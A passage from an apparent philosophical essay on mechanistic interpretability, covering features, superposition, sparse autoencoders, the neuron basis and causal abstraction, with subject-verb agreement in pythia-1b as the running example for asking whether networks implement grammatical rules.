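| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
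| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

In the first and third sentences, everything the model computes up to "Tower" is the same, so the stored fact can't have moved from layer 16 to layer 20. The difference must come from the words that follow or from the tracing method. Benz and colleagues worked through only a few such cases by hand, and the results tended to fall in the same general region of the model.

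The cause might also be spread over several layers. Budding herself suggests this, since networks often have several layers that do similar work. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits facts in the model Gemma-2-2B by changing all the MLP blocks from layer 3 to layer 10. *Moir* (2026) reports that recall of facts is concentrated in Qwen3-8B, mostly in layers 8 to 17, but is much more widely distributed in OLMo2. It also reports that the weights involved serve other abilities, such as writing code and doing mathematics. A cause spread out in this way can still be a common cause, because Davies didn't require it to occupy a single layer. But its boundary is harder to draw, and without a boundary we can't distinguish the cause of one fact from the network as a whole.

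Facts also differ from rules. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns facts, because they are easy to define and score, and that the findings of this research may not hold for other kinds of learning. The location of the Eiffel Tower concerns one subject, whereas the agreement rule covers every noun. Even a perfect edit of the tower's location would show only that different sentences about the tower have a common cause. Yao and colleagues provide better evidence about agreement. They pasted activations into pythia-1b that the model had produced for a partner sentence. The verb changed because of states the model already used, so the worry about added causes applies less to their result.

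### A physical cause with an abstract description

The common factor in this account is physical. In the LSTM, it includes unit 776 and its connections, which exist in a particular machine and can be damaged. It counts as the factor for a *rule* because of the range of cases it serves, which a theory specifies. The axiom for *a* groups ten sentences, and a speaker has tacit knowledge of the axiom if one state inside the speaker groups them in the same way.

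The view can therefore accept the causal argument for physicalism without identifying the rule with one setting of the weights. Swapping two units moves the common factor elsewhere in the machine, but the same sentences still depend on it. Two copies of a model have different physical factors arranged in the same way. The view is also compatible with Platonism, because it doesn't settle whether the theory that the network mirrors is an abstract object. The view explains how a network could be more closely related to one theory than to another with the same consequences.

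Wright doubted that the theory was needed. He argued that one could keep the list of 100 axioms and add a separate statement about causes, such as that a single state is involved in understanding every sentence containing *a*. This would describe the speaker just as accurately, so he asked why anyone should prefer axioms about what *a* means. The 21 axioms are shorter, and they explain that the ten sentences belong together because they are all about John. But Wright is right that this adds no cause beyond the state itself, since the axiom describes what the state contributes.

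Wright's own proposal compares speakers to homing pigeons. A scientist who wants to understand how a pigeon finds its way home could first write a program that would guide any device with the pigeon's senses, and then find out how the bird embodies it. Wright saw no reason for each axiom of the program to correspond to exactly one state of the bird. This would suit networks that spread a job over several layers or keep spare components for it. But it also means giving up the simple test of changing one state and counting the sentences that change. Wright also acknowledged that philosophers had yet to explain what it means for a system to "embody" information.

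## What a feature is

A direction in the activations that marks "keys", "dogs" and "children" as plural could be the shared physical property that Davies required. Interpretability researchers call such a direction a feature, but they also call neurons features, and they may say that being plural is a feature of the word "keys". Whether networks have the property Davies required depends partly on which meaning of "feature" we use.

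### Five uses of the word

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) discusses this ambiguity using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is what it is about, and its vehicle is the internal thing that carries that content. In a mercury thermometer, the content is the temperature and the vehicle is the height of the mercury. Similarly, the plurality of a noun is a content, and a neuron that responds to plural nouns is a vehicle.

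Researchers use "feature" for the content and for at least four overlapping kinds of vehicle. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's list is also a direction, and it can be a node in a circuit, a map of how parts of a network affect one another. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas becomes active as an intermediate step before the model answers "Austin".

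| Use of "feature" | Type, which can recur | Token, which can't |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | being plural | this printed "keys" being plural |
| Neuron | a particular neuron in the design of pythia-1b | its activation at "keys" in one run |
| Direction | the line for plural nouns | the strength along it at "keys" in one run |
| Autoencoder entry | the entry for forms of "grow" | its strength at "growing" in one run |
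| Circuit node | the step for Texas | its activation during one question about Dallas |

Even if a network computed a strength of exactly 0.8 at both "keys" and "dogs", these would be two tokens of the feature. Researchers who say they have found a feature mean a type, but they change a token when they switch it off in the middle of a sentence.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding definition, in which a feature is any subspace of the activations (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). Showing that a feature means something requires separate evidence.

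### Strength times direction

Researchers who look for directions assume that the activations at one position are roughly a sum:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, each $d_i$ is a direction, written as a list of the same length, and $f_i$ is a number giving the strength of that direction in $x$. At the word "keys", one term might stand for plural, another for metal objects and another for music, and nearly all the other strengths would be zero.

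The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability research, separates the assumption that features add together and grow stronger by scaling, as in the formula, from the assumption that each feature is a single line. It treats the first as more important, because the field would have to start again if that assumption were false. If only the second were false, most interpretability work could adapt. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that feature would need two dimensions.

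A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another. A model that needs more can use directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. The smallest example has three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

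Suppose three directions stand for plural nouns, digits and question marks. The network reads a direction by taking its dot product with the activations, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, so reading one while another is active gives a false signal, called interference. A threshold that sets negative readings to zero can remove this interference.

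| Active directions | Readings of $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $d_1$ and $d_2$ at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| $d_1$ at 1, $d_2$ at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The threshold recovers a single active direction perfectly. When two are active, it gets their strengths wrong and can lose the weaker one, and when all three are active, the activations cancel completely. Superposition therefore works best for properties that rarely occur together in a piece of text, such as being a plural noun and being a digit.

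More dimensions reduce the interference. Two directions chosen at random in 2,048 dimensions have a dot product of around 0.02 in size, positive or negative. If fifty other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference is typically about 0.16. Some of this interference is now positive, so the threshold has to be above zero, and a weak but real signal may fall below it.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

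Researchers turned to directions because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. If superposition is the cause, the meaningful units are directions across many neurons, and researchers have to find them.

A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps, which *BehaviorBox* (2025) sets out in nearly this form:

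$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a long list of strengths $f$, and $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds them up to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. The two $b$ terms are constants. Training adjusts all the $W$ and $b$ terms to make this quantity small:

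$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight, $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could simply copy its input. Nor would the reconstruction error pick out a particular set of directions, because for any invertible matrix $M$

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,f = (W_{\text{dec}}M)(M^{-1}f)$$

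so different directions with different strengths can produce the same sum. The preference for one list over another comes largely from the penalty, which measures how economical a description is and has no access to what the language model does next.

If a single direction of length 1 is present at strength $s$, the total is smallest when the autoencoder's estimate of that strength is $s - \lambda/2$. The estimate is therefore always too low, and it is zero for any strength below $\lambda/2$.

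The penalty also favours entries that combine properties. Grindrod describes a small autoencoder with five entries, for circle, square, red, blue and green, and a larger one with six, for "red circle", "blue square" and so on. Suppose blue and square are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. Separate entries add 2 to the sum that $\lambda$ multiplies. A single "blue square" entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well and adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If there is room for more entries, the autoencoder therefore has a lower loss when it doesn't separate colour from shape.

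In a related problem, called absorption, an entry for women's names becomes an entry for women's names other than "Lily", because "Lily" has its own entry. The same could happen with agreement if an autoencoder had an entry for "keys" that already included being plural. Its plural entry could then stay at zero for that word, and a researcher who looked only at the list might conclude that the model treats "keys" as an exception, when the autoencoder had introduced the exception.

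### Is a direction what Davies asked for?

Davies's doubt about distributed networks was that their patterns vary. But two patterns can differ as wholes and still have a part in common:

$$x_{\text{keys}} = f\,d + r_{\text{keys}}, \qquad x_{\text{dogs}} = f'\,d + r_{\text{dogs}}$$

The remainders $r$ may be unrelated. If they are at right angles to $d$, any part of the network that takes the dot product with $d$ responds only to the strengths $f$ and $f'$. One set of weights can then handle both words for the same reason. The late attention head in pythia-1b seems to work this way, since it carries number along effectively a single direction. This looks very like a physical property that triggers a common process.

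*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three tests of whether a direction represents something, using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive, because it responded to the bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. It was specific, because only the bridge produced its strongest activations. It also affected the model's output. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Grindrod calls this kind of steering somewhat artificial, because it often needs strengths that the model never reaches by itself. It shows that the direction *can* affect the output, but not what the direction does at ordinary strengths.

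The main objection is that every list of activations has some component along every line, so having one is trivial. Grindrod makes a similar point by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet and each sheet cut into ten columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and one could rebuild many words from a shared stock of them, but we would learn only about fonts and paper from the columns, not about meaning. So a direction that helps to reconstruct "keys" and "dogs" is their shared constituent in Davies's sense only if something later in the network responds to it.

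The lists also depend on the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the seed. For one block of the model Llama 3 8B, each list had about 131,000 entries, and the lists shared only 30 percent of them. Paulo and Belrose saw the same kind of disagreement in three language models, at several layers and with two datasets. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more stable than a newer design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries. They conclude that a list is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not an inventory of what the model really uses.

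The entries also depend on the size of the list. According to Grindrod, lists grew within a year from 4,096 entries to as many as 34 million, far more than the words in a model's vocabulary. As a list grows, a broad entry often splits into several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work Grindrod summarises, found that small lists lacked entries that would have improved their reconstructions, while large lists had entries that broke down into those of smaller lists. They concluded that no list size gives the privileged set of units. Grindrod regards the argument as preliminary because it concerns only two autoencoders.

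Williams and colleagues doubt that we should expect a network to have one correct list of features, though it may have one that current methods find badly. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true division of nature, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to predict its output, control it or explain a mistake. Joshi and colleagues add that an autoencoder establishes only that a sparse description fits the activations well. Automatic descriptions of features can score highly even when the underlying structure is random.

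These results are strong evidence against treating a list of features as the network's own vocabulary. They are weaker evidence against Davies's common factor, which doesn't require a single correct breakdown of everything else in the activations. Similarly, if a city has one bridge, everyone who drives across the river uses it, however we draw the districts. The evidence for the direction in pythia-1b comes from tracing what the attention head does, so it would hold even if no two autoencoders agreed.

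### Neurons reconsidered

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Neurons and directions are less opposed than they sound. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out, each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Apart from a constant, an MLP block's contribution is therefore

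$$m = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its vector. This is again strength times direction, but the sum is exact and its directions come from the model's own training. No second random seed is involved. Exchanging two neurons only changes the order of the terms.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly a mistake to think individual neurons have several unrelated jobs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90 percent had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons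 interpretable, on its most generous measure.

According to Cammarata, much of what looks like a mixture is the result of growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. The example shows why the second choice matters. Davies wanted a common property, but although the neuron has one continuous history, "do it yourself" and a word that merely contains "iy" don't obviously share one.

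*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

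Classifying neurons by their output makes their roles look simpler, but it can group cases that a rule distinguishes. A neuron that favours "are" after both "the keys" and "you" would have a single function by this standard. It would not be a neuron for plural subjects, because "you" takes "are" even when it refers to one person.

How many neurons a model needs is a separate question. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. This model sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need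 if their error may rise by the same 2.9 percent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

Nobody could follow 286,000 neurons by hand, but a single behaviour may involve far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement.

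Superposition may still matter outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where there is more need for it, but not in the MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. This is plausible given the sizes in Pythia-1b, where 16 layers of 8,192 MLP neurons, or 131,072 neurons in total, add their vectors to a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Most of those vectors must overlap with others, even if each neuron serves only one function.

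Both the neurons and the direction belong in an account of agreement. In pythia-1b, each neuron that responds to plural nouns adds its own vector to the residual stream, and the attention head picks up grammatical number from the total. The common factor for plural subjects could be a direction to which several neurons contribute, and a complete list of labeled neurons might omit it.

### Content alone or in a network

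Suppose researchers agree that a certain direction is the vehicle. It might stand for grammatically plural nouns, for groups of more than one thing, or for words ending in "s". With Beckmann and Queloz's tests, researchers investigate this one feature at a time by checking what activates the feature, what doesn't, and what it affects.

Grindrod asks whether a feature can have content independently of other features. Atomists, such as Jerry Fodor in his later work, hold that a unit means what it does whatever else the system contains. On a compositional view, features are the basic parts of word meanings, so the meaning of "king" might consist of *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*. Holists hold that a unit's meaning depends on its relations to many or all of the others.

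Grindrod rejects the compositional view after looking at actual features. For "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, an autoencoder gave four noticeable entries. The strongest was for forms of "grow", and the others were for "-ing" endings, for words that predict "me" or "myself", and for verbs to do with the body. An entry for "grow" hardly breaks down the meaning of "growing". In a sample from the model Gemma-2-2b, Grindrod found entries for salt, roofs and air conditioning, none of which looks like a basic component of other meanings.

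Grindrod prefers holism. Models place words with similar meanings near one another, and researchers commonly treat two models as capturing a word's meaning in the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this view, meaning depends on the network of similarities, which can include features as well as words. Grindrod sees one obstacle, which is that a third direction always lies between any two, and this could make the features infinite in number and the network impossible to draw. The reply is that not every direction is a meaningful feature. For example, the direction halfway between salt and air conditioning need not represent anything sensible.

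The instability of autoencoders makes this harder to accept. If a feature's content depends on its relations to the other features, we need to know what the other features are, and Paulo and Belrose's two lists for the same model differ. A holist would have to say either that the entries shared by both lists mean different things in each, or that the relevant features are the ones the model itself uses, which we can't determine from the lists.

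Grammatical number may not need so much. "Scissors" is plural although it can refer to one object, "furniture" is singular although it usually refers to several, and "children" is plural but has no final "s". A direction that is active for "scissors" and "children" but not for "furniture" is a good candidate for grammatical number, and a better one if it also affects verbs. Its content then depends on relations to nouns and verbs, but that is no reason to think it also depends on the entry for salt.

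### From a feature to a rule

Even a perfect feature for plural nouns would not be the agreement rule. Suppose that at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" the final stream contains a direction $d$ for "the subject is plural", at strength $f$. Let $u$ be the difference between the model's stored lists for "are" and "is". If we ignore a final rescaling step, the feature's contribution to the choice of verb is

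$$f\,(u \cdot d)$$

which is an amount added to the logarithm of the odds of "are" against "is". With $f = 2$ and $u \cdot d = 0.5$, the contribution is 1, and the odds of "are" become about 2.7 times as high. If $u \cdot d$ is zero, the model has the information and the verb doesn't depend on it. If $u \cdot d$ is −0.5, the same feature pushes the model towards "is" after plural subjects. The feature is identical in all three cases, but only in the first does it help the model to conform to the English rule.

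Williams and colleagues count a state as a representation only if its function is to carry information that drives appropriate behaviour. By that standard, a direction that the model never uses does not represent "plural". But a model could use a "plural" direction to choose "these" over "this", or "they" over "it", and still ignore it when choosing a verb.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish a feature, which connects many appearances of one thing, from a circuit, which can connect many facts under one principle. In "The key to the cabinets", a feature for plural nouns should be active at "cabinets", because that noun is plural. To follow the agreement rule, the network also has to carry the singular number of "key" to the verb and keep the plural number of "cabinets" from determining the verb's form.

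## When a network implements an abstract rule

When we say that a network carries the number of "key" to the verb and ignores "cabinets", we are describing an algorithm, a procedure with definite steps. A programmer could write this algorithm in a few lines of code, but nothing inside pythia-1b resembles those lines. Computer scientists would say that the network could still *implement* the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction gives one precise account of implementation, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to states spread over many neurons.

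### Matching interventions

The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and its weights determine the functions. An algorithm for agreement can have as few as three variables:

$$\text{subject} \;\rightarrow\; N \;\rightarrow\; V$$

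One function finds the number $N$ of the subject noun. The other turns "plural" into "are" and "singular" into "is", which gives the verb $V$.

Two maps connect the models. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, for instance by turning a long list of activations into "$N$ is plural". The map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the algorithm and $\text{Run}$ the state in which a model ends up. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates,

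$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

If the equation holds, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. When $i$ changes nothing, the equation requires only that the network and the algorithm give the same verb for ordinary sentences, which is conformity. The full condition is stronger because the equation must also hold for the other interventions.

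### One exchange by hand

Suppose a very small network represents the subject of a sentence with two activations. Its next layer computes the pair's position along the direction $d = (0.6,\, 0.8)$ and outputs "are" if the position is above 0.5 and "is" otherwise. The direction perpendicular to $d$ encodes whether the subject is alive.

| Subject | Activations | Position along $d$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
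| The key | (0, 0) | 0 | is |
| The keys | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | are |
| The dog | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | is |
| The dogs | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | are |

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and moves part of the source's state into the base. Take "The key" as the base and "The keys" as the source. Moving only the position along $d$ gives

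$$(0,\, 0) + (1 - 0)\,(0.6,\, 0.8) = (0.6,\, 0.8)$$

The position is now 1, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The matching intervention in the algorithm sets $N$ to plural but leaves the subject as "key", and the verb also becomes "are".

These two sentences differ only in number, so copying the whole state would have had the same effect. A harder test uses "The keys" as base and "The dog" as source, because these subjects also differ in animacy. Copying the source's position along $d$ changes the base's activations from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0), and the network writes "is", as the algorithm requires. These are the activations for "The key", so the subject has become singular but is still inanimate. If the researcher had guessed instead that the second activation holds number, copying the source's 0.6 over the base's 0.8 would have given (0.6, 0.6), whose position along $d$ is 0.84, and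 the network would still have written "are".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The four subjects make 16 pairs of base and source.

| What the researcher moves | Exchanges that match the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Position along $d$ | 16 of 16 |
| Second activation only | 14 of 16 |
| First activation only | 10 of 16 |
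| Both activations | 16 of 16 |

The wrong guess about the second activation still scores 88 percent. Four of the 16 pairs use the same sentence as base and source, so they measure only ordinary accuracy.

Moving both activations also gives a perfect score, because the network then writes the source's verb. Block's lookup machine passes in the same way. Its intermediate state is the entry it has found, and a researcher could group all the entries that have "are" beside them under "plural". Moving an entry from one run to another would then change the verb as the algorithm requires, even though the entries have nothing in common inside the machine. So a system can satisfy the definition of causal abstraction without having the common cause that Davies wanted. To establish a common cause, a researcher also has to show that something smaller than the whole state carries grammatical number for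 many nouns, or change the weights and see whether the change affects all plural subjects together.

### Searching for the direction

In a real network, nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search looks for it by rotating the space of activations, exchanging a fixed number of the new coordinates and rotating back. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the small example, the search should turn one axis by about 53 degrees, to (0.6, 0.8).

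Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe an early success in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The network had learned a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. It received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the two intermediate results, but they found a match after rotating the activations. Others have used such methods on arithmetic, factual recall and syntax, including filler-gap constructions. Futrell and Mahowald count causal interventions among the evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure.

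### A second algorithm for the same verbs

Exchanges can also distinguish between algorithms that behave identically on every sentence. Let $s$ be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let $l$ be the same for the latest noun. The ordinary algorithm chooses the verb from $s$. A rival algorithm first computes $m = s \cdot l$, which is 1 if the two nouns match in number and −1 if they don't. It then chooses the verb from $m \cdot l$, which reverses the latest noun's number if the nouns don't match. Since $l \cdot l = 1$, $m \cdot l$ always equals $s$, so the two algorithms give the same verb for every sentence, as Quine's grammars did.

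The two algorithms differ when a researcher moves an intermediate value from a source input to a base input. Suppose the base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The keys to the cabinets". In the ordinary algorithm, moving $s$ leaves the verb as "are", because both subjects are plural. In the rival algorithm, the base receives $m = 1$ from the source but keeps its own $l = -1$, so the verb becomes "is".

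A network could store $s$ and $l$ in two activations and choose the verb from $s$ alone, which looks like the ordinary algorithm. A researcher could also describe the same states with the coordinates $(m, l)$, without losing information, because $s = m \cdot l$. The base, which is (1, −1) in the original coordinates, becomes (−1, −1) in the new ones. Moving $m = 1 $ into it gives (1, −1), and translating back gives $s = -1$. The network then writes "is", as the rival algorithm requires, and the same procedure also gives the required verb for every other pair of sentences. If any reversible translation is acceptable, this network implements both algorithms.

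### From Putnam's argument to a theorem

Hilary Putnam raised a more drastic version of this problem in 1988, and John Searle raised a similar one in 1992. With enough freedom in how we label physical states, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label its state at noon "has read *keys*" and its state a minute later "writes *are*", the rock has carried out a step of the agreement rule.

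One reply is that an implementation must also cover what would have happened with other inputs. The labelling of the rock doesn't determine what it would have done after "key". David Chalmers added that the system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way. Causal abstraction includes both requirements, which rule out the rock as described. But the network with two activations meets them and still implements the rival.

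Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If the translation can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
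3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would make it the network's clear first choice.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding, even though the assumption sounds strong. The third assumption can fail in models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold fairly well in practice.

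The proof uses the fact that the inputs can be numbered, which means that the states the network actually enters can be numbered too. There are far more real numbers than such states, so the translation can give each state a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole state. Exchanging coordinates between codes then produces combinations that never occur in normal use. The translation can assign each combination any unused setting of the activations that leads to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that there are enough of these settings. The problem is that the translation performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into a word.

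### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Proving that such translations exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as translations. They compared these with rotations and with exchanges of individual neurons.

The experiment was first repeated with pairs of objects. When rotations were used to translate between the network and the two-comparison algorithm, the match became much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate results are easier to locate in earlier layers. With more flexible translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex translation achieved a match of more than 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights.

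The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 and 410 million weights. In a typical input, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task. Yet flexible translations matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights.

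By definition, an algorithm that solves a task can't be an abstraction of a network that fails it, because their outputs differ even without intervention. The scores were high because they measure the network's outputs after an exchange of activations, and a powerful translation can learn to supply activations that produce the right name. A high score alongside poor ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the translation has learned the task itself.

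Geiger, Harding and Icard play down these results somewhat. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required translations even with reversible networks of many layers. This is true for only one of the algorithms, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Every kind of translation scored about 50 percent on it, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation networks were too small. The flexible translations worked very well for the other algorithms.

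### Allowing only linear translations

The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. This excludes the rival in the small network. A linear function of $s$ and $l$ has opposite values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whereas $s \cdot l$ is 1 at both, so no rotation can turn $m$ into a coordinate. The restriction also helped with the real models. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the score for linear translations rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, and was nearly perfect only at the end.

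Allowing only linear translations has some justification, because attention heads and neurons begin by taking dot products with the activations, so the next component can pick up a linear direction in one step. But a network has many steps and can use information stored in ways that a linear translation would miss. For example, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the size of an activation pattern recorded a symbol's place in the sequence, an arrangement they compared to the layers of an onion.

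It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained language model that represents a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the circle of weekdays as evidence that such representations exist, but Geiger and his co-authors count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension, so the disagreement is partly about what "linear" means.

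Linear translations can mislead too. Sutter and colleagues mention earlier studies in which linear translations sometimes scored above chance on random networks. They also cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that exchanging values along a direction can change the output by activating a parallel pathway that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Other researchers replied that this depends on the evaluation method and on what one means by a cause.

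### Testing new inputs and counting complexity

A second remedy is to test the translation on inputs that were not used to find it. In the task with names, Sutter and colleagues tested the translation on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, and the score was low. This restriction seems the best motivated of the three, because a rule covers cases that nobody has tried yet. If a supposed number state works for "key" and "dog" but not for "walrus", the researcher has found something that applies only to certain nouns.

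The requirement also makes the translation useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues on predicting how a model will behave when a familiar task changes in an irrelevant way. For example, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira. Knowing where the model stored the algorithm's variables helped predict whether it would still answer correctly.

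But generalisation doesn't rule out the rival translation in the small network. New inputs can reveal that a translation relies on memorised answers, but $m = s \cdot l$ uses none and works for any new noun whose number the network stores in the same way.

One could then measure how complex each translation is and prefer the algorithm that needs the simplest one. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and point out that researchers never settled the same question about probes. A single multiplication is simple by most standards. It adds a lot of complexity only if rotations are treated as adding none, and which operations to treat this way is partly a convention, as it was for grammars.

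Comparing networks avoids some of this difficulty. For the model with 410 million weights, a translation with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start. Translations with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. However complexity is measured, the model needed a simpler translation after training than before, and it is natural to attribute the difference to what it had learned.

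The small network also suggests a restriction on interventions, not just on translations. If a researcher sets the second activation, $l$, to zero, the network still chooses the right verb, as the ordinary algorithm would if it had no record of the latest noun. The rival algorithm can't choose any verb without $l$, so it doesn't describe this result correctly. Exchanges never reveal this failure because they only move values that some sentence produces, and the theorem covers only interventions of that kind. However, wider interventions can put a large network into states that it would never normally enter and that may reveal little about how it normally works.

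Geiger, Harding and Icard would keep the permissive definition. They discuss a circuit much like the rival, in which the result of one comparison never appears but a researcher can recover it from two other values. On their view, the circuit implements the algorithm because the translation gives a researcher full control over its behaviour in the algorithm's terms. But they think it lacks a good explanation, which would let us predict how the system will handle new inputs or further learning. This is a reasonable way to use the word "implement", but it means that implementing the agreement rule isn't enough for having it. Otherwise, every sufficiently large network that chose the right verbs would have the rule and all its rivals. To have the rule, a network must also pass the more demanding tests.

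### A physical network and an abstract algorithm

Causal abstraction relates two mathematical objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that a claim about a physical system has to start from a causal model of that system. Scientists still have to discover such a model for a brain, but engineers already have one for pythia-1b because they chose its arithmetic. The remaining physical question is whether the chip carries out that arithmetic correctly.

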